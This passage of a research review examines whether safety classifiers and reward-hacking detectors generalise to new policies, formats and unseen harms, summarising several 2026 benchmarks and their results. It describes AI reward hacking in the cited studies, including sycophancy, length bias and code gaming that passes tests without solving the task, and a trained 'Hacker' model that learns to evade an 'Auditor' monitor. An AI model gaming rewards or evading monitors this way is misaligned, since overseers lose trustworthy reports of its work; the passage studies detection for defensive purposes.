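Longer lists have the same problem in a milder form. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts the fixed categories in safety classifiers: six in Google's ShieldGemma, nine in LlavaGuard and 14 in Meta's Llama Guard. LlavaGuard's users can switch a category off or adjust its rules but can't add one.

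### Three different tests

A website that uses one of these classifiers might redefine a category, for example by allowing nudity in medical teaching. It might write a rule about something the classifier never learned to flag, such as gambling. Or its users might start posting something harmful that no rule mentions.

Good results on one kind of change are weak evidence of how a classifier will handle the others, though researchers tend to describe all of them as adapting to new policies. Tests with redefined categories show whether a classifier follows instructions about familiar content, while tests with a new category described in the prompt show whether it can recognise content from a written definition. Neither kind of test shows whether the classifier would flag a harm that nobody has described, and most of the evidence comes from tests with redefined categories.

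### Reading the rules at the time of use

An ordinary safety classifier estimates P(harmful | image). A policy-conditioned classifier also takes the current rules as text and estimates P(violation | image, rules), so its operator can change the rules without retraining it. If one policy allows an image and another forbids it, a classifier that ignores the rules must be wrong under one of them, because it gives the same answer under both.

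Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test around such images in *PolicyShiftGuard*. They defined seven categories of risk and wrote several policies for each. For example, a medical policy allows nudity in an educational setting, while a strict family policy forbids it everywhere. Each prompt contains one policy from each category, and an image is unsafe if it breaks any of these seven policies.

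To label the images, three vision-language models recorded facts about each one, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote, then used a program to apply each policy's rule to the facts. New policies take little work to test, because the program can relabel the images from the recorded facts. But the list of facts is fixed, like a robot's list of features, so a policy that depends on anything else would require new annotation.

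Song and colleagues also trained their own classifier on pairs of prompts with the same image, where one policy blocks the image and the other allows it. If s is the model's score for "unsafe" and m is a chosen margin, part of the training loss is

loss = max(0, m − (s under the blocking policy − s under the allowing policy))

With a margin of 1, scores of 2.0 and 1.6 give a loss of 0.6, and scores of 2.5 and 0.5 give no loss. The model can reduce this loss only by responding to the difference between the policies, since the image is the same. When the researchers removed this term, the average F1 score of the larger model fell from 76.9 to 59.2. (F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), here on a scale from 0 to 100.)

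### Results with redefined categories

The test has 2,000 cases. Half use 16 policies from the family used in the first stage of training, and the other half use 12 held-out policies. The next table gives results for the held-out policies. The last column, the policy shift score, is the percentage of pairs in which the model gets both cases right. The two cases in a pair have the same image but opposite correct answers. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that guesses at random averages 25%.

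| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 50.7% | 9.9 | 1.1% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7 billion parameters | 51.6% | 54.2 | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 12.1 | 0.0% |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion parameters | 69.9% | 67.0 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.9% | 57.8 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 74.2 | 55.9% |

F1 is misleading here. Llama Guard 4 flags very few cases and is right about half the time, so about half of the cases must be violations. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have an F1 of about 67, the same as PolicyShiftGuard's. The other two columns show that PolicyShiftGuard does respond to the rules. It started as Qwen2.5-VL, whose policy shift score was zero.

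PolicyShiftGuard is still less accurate on new rules. Its accuracy was 86.3% on the 16 policies from the familiar family and about 16 points lower on the held-out ones. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, was more accurate on the held-out policies but got fewer of the pairs right. People reached 90%.

The 12 held-out policies redefine the same seven categories and add none. The results therefore show that a classifier can be trained to follow new rules about familiar content, but not whether it can do so for new kinds of content.

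Piao and colleagues ran a more direct experiment, in which they trained a model under one policy and tested it under five. They took harmful images and used an image editor to make a harmless version of each, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled 62 such pairs under policies ranging from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss. The first column below is accuracy, because no image breaks the most permissive policy, and the others are F1:

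| Training | Policy 1 (most permissive) | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuned on policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on policy 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuned on policy 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

The researchers conclude that current methods can't generalise across policies. The second row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because every training example under policy 1 was labelled "safe" and the model simply learned to output "safe". In the other rows, which are more informative, improvements mostly failed to transfer and training sometimes did harm. Fine-tuning on policy 5 raised the score on that policy by 14 points and changed the others by seven points or less, which is about eight images for policy 1. Fine-tuning on policy 4 raised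 the score on that policy by three points but lowered the score on policy 5 by 12.

Commercially useful classifiers showed a similar pattern. QwenGuard, which also has 7 billion parameters, scored 84.6 on the benchmark that accompanies its own training data, compared with 57.1 for an untuned general-purpose model. Averaged over the five policies, however, QwenGuard scored only 32.8, and the untuned model scored 48.7. Piao and colleagues' best classifier, trained with reinforcement learning on edited pairs of images, scored 49.4. This is only 0.7 points above the model with no safety training, and the test is too small to establish a difference of that size.

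### New categories described in the prompt

Xu and colleagues tested their classifier on eight categories that they describe as new: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. For each category, they gave the model a written definition and four text examples, with no images. This method doesn't require collecting harmful pictures for every new rule.

The 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and a larger open model, and much better than LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3. The 2-billion-parameter version tended to keep using its original categories even when the prompt defined new ones. The 8-billion-parameter version performed best with four examples and got worse with more.

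Most of the eight categories were not really new, though. The original definition of weapons and substance abuse includes guns, alcohol and drugs, the definition of disasters includes fires, and the definition of hate includes bullying. The model had therefore trained on much of this content under broader headings, and had to learn narrower ones. Gambling and cults are better examples of new categories, since they don't appear in any of the original definitions.

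The experiment shows that a model trained on a fixed list can still use a new definition. Xu and colleagues credit their varied training questions, some of which ask for an explanation or a choice among categories instead of just a label. But the result is modest, because their model only matched a general-purpose model that had received no training for this task.

### Adding policies to the training data

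If a classifier handles new policies badly, an obvious remedy is to train it on more policies. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 600-million-parameter text classifier.

They were mainly concerned with harm that appears in an unfamiliar format. An attempt to leak private data might be a direct request to a chatbot, or a single action in a long record of an AI agent's work. Both belong to a known category of harm, so this is closer to covariate shift, as with a badly lit cat, than to a new class. The researchers had a language model rewrite 1,000 safety cases as conversations, records of single agents and records of several agents working together. They then trained the classifier to produce similar internal features for different versions of the same case.

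They tested it on three benchmarks. ATBench contains records of agents using tools. PolicyGuardBench asks whether an agent broke a given policy, and DynaBench asks the same about conversations under rules that vary from case to case. The figures are F1 scores:

| Classifier | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 |
| Trained on several formats | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |
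| Trained on several formats, with policies added | 66.54 | 70.26 | 75.32 |

Training on several formats raised scores on all three benchmarks, even though the training data included no specific policies. Adding policies then raised the score on PolicyGuardBench by 5.5 points, on DynaBench by 0.4 and on ATBench by 0.1.

The added policies came from PolicyGuardBench's training set, and Pham and colleagues note that these policies cover the same area as the test set. The classifier evidently learned something about those policies, but hardly improved at following policies in general. This is one experiment with a very small model, and a wider variety of policies might transfer better.

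Pham and colleagues distinguish a policy the classifier hasn't seen from content it hasn't seen, such as a new type of tool or a new way of causing harm. They say they don't claim robustness to entirely new areas of safety.

### Transfer between kinds of cheating

Kinds of reward hacking are harder to list in advance, because optimization keeps producing behaviour that the designers didn't expect. A detector trained on some kinds would be more useful if it also caught others.

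In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with three kinds of cheating. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user even when this makes the answer less accurate. Length bias means writing long answers because the reward model scores them higher. Code gaming means passing a program's tests without solving the problem.

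For each kind, they trained two models against a fixed reward model. One, the Hacker, learns to get high rewards while avoiding detection. The other, the Auditor, is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and estimates the probability that a response is genuine.

The Auditor needs examples of cheating, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good. The researchers therefore compare each one with a pair of responses that people have already ranked:

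suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's reward exceeds the preferred response's, divided by the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. C measures how closely the direction in which the activations changed matches the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one, and equals 1 when the directions are the same. If the rejected response has a reward of 1, the preferred one 4 and the Hacker's 7, then G is (7 − 4) / (4 − 1) = 1. With this G, a C of 0.9 gives a suspicion of 0.1, and a C of 0.2 gives 0.8.

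This calculation doesn't require anyone to describe the cheating, which helps when the cheating is new, but the Auditor still learns from the particular exploits that the Hacker found. When it was trained and tested on the same kind of exploit, its AUROC was 0.79 for length bias and 0.84 for code gaming. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on length bias, or the reverse, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77. When it was trained on code gaming and tested on either of the others, or the reverse, it fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not far above chance. Sycophancy and length bias both exploit how a reward model scores prose, so it makes sense that they leave similar traces.

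The cheating itself spread more easily. The sycophancy rate of a Hacker trained only on code gaming rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the Hacker received no reward for sycophancy. A developer who saw the cheating on code and trained a detector for it could therefore miss the sycophancy.

The researchers also used the Auditor during training, multiplying each reward by Aᵞ, where A is the estimated probability that the response is genuine and γ sets the severity of the penalty. Among high-scoring responses, A averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, these averages would reduce a reward of 10 to 7.9 and 0.44 respectively. Without the Auditor, the trained model gamed the tests in 61.3% of coding cases. An Auditor trained on code gaming reduced this to 19.6%, but one trained on sycophancy reduced it only to 48.2%. An Auditor trained on all three kinds of exploit reduced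 it to 21.4%, so a single detector can cover several known kinds with little loss of effectiveness.

### Comparing several attempts

A detector can also look for attempts that differ from the others. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this with TRACE, a collection of 517 records of coding agents at work, 268 of which contain cheating. A language model generated the records from a list of 54 types of cheating, and three software engineers checked them. The detectors did not receive the list.

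GPT-5.2's detection score was 45% when it judged one record at a time and 63% when it judged records in groups of up to ten. A larger share of honest records in a group helped, presumably because they showed the model what normal work looked like. Cheating that depended on the meaning of the task was harder to detect than cheating visible in the form of the code.

The detection score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding cheating and one for finding honest work, although the paper sometimes describes it as the share of cheating that the model caught. On 268 dishonest and 249 honest records, random guessing would score about 50%. The 45% for single records is therefore worse than guessing, and the model may have labeled most of them honest. The gain from comparison is encouraging, but 63% is still weak. The two figures also aren't perfectly comparable, because the mix of records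 in a group affects the score.

Comparing attempts also helps detect new kinds of cheating, because the detector doesn't need an earlier example of the same kind. But this only works if the group contains enough honest attempts. If a policy model learns to cheat in the same way every time, no attempt stands out, just as OnlineRubrics could not find a fault that every response shared.

### Detectors on unfamiliar data

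Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined reward-hacking data from 11 public sources, including TRACE, and sorted it into six categories. They then asked six general-purpose language models to estimate the probability of cheating in 5,021 cases from six of the sources.

The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962 and was right in 93.1% of cases. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUROC of 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35% of the honest cases. So a good general-purpose model can detect much of the known cheating without special training.

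The average does not show that models do worse on long records of agents using tools. On TRACE and a similar source called MALT, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other sources, and the share of cheating they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The sources also differ in length, format and the kinds of cheating they contain, so tool use may not be the cause.

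These results look much better than GPT-5.2's 45% on single records. Qwen 3.5 Flash was right on 80.2% of the 936 cases from TRACE and MALT. Even if it got all 419 MALT cases right, it must have judged at least 64% of the TRACE records correctly, one at a time. The models, instructions and measures differ, but judging records separately can't be the only reason for the low score in the TRACE experiment.

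Quan and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, as a detector. They left one source out of training at a time and tested the model on it. Training raised the AUROC on five of the six held-out sources, in one case from 0.745 to 0.984. On the sixth, School of Reward Hacks, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. The average rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but the model's confidence in some of its errors also rose sharply.

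Several sources contain the same kinds of cheating, so leaving out a source does not necessarily leave out a kind of cheating. The failure was worse when the format changed. Training on free-form responses raised the AUROC on other free-form responses from 0.783 to 0.997, but lowered it on multiple-choice questions from 0.587 to 0.445. Training on multiple-choice questions lowered the AUROC on free-form responses to 0.492. Only the multiple-choice data contains sycophancy, so the kind of cheating changed along with the format. In either case, a nearly perfect score on familiar data did not predict performance on the other set.

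### Harms that nobody has described

None of these experiments fully tests whether a classifier can detect a kind of harm that nobody had described in advance. TRACE comes closest, because the detectors didn't receive its list of cheating types, but the cheating still came from types the researchers had written down. A stricter test would need a kind of harm that was absent from the training data, the prompt and the generator's instructions. That would be difficult to find, because general-purpose models are trained on so much text about harm and cheating.

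Some methods could at least bring such cases to someone's attention. During training, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o examine the images their classifier got wrong and update the written policy if its definitions didn't cover an image. After three rounds on a subset of the data, accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 75.2% when they updated only the model. However, the researchers knew the classifier was wrong because the images already had labels. A website whose classifier accepts a new kind of harmful image will have no label to reveal the mistake.

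A classifier can also refer doubtful cases to a person. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold intended to let their classifier decide at least 80% of cases itself. On the three unfamiliar benchmarks, it decided between 73% and 78%. When trained without a term that penalises unjustified confidence, it decided only 34% to 42%, leaving most cases to people. But as with open-set scores, a classifier may be confident about a new kind of harm, and if it accepts such a case, no reviewer sees it.

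Policy conditioning removes one source of delay. Once a website's staff have described a new harm, they can add the description to the prompt and start using it without collecting images or retraining the classifier. They should still test it on real examples, because classifiers follow new rules unevenly. Someone must also notice the harm and describe it well enough for the classifier to recognise it.
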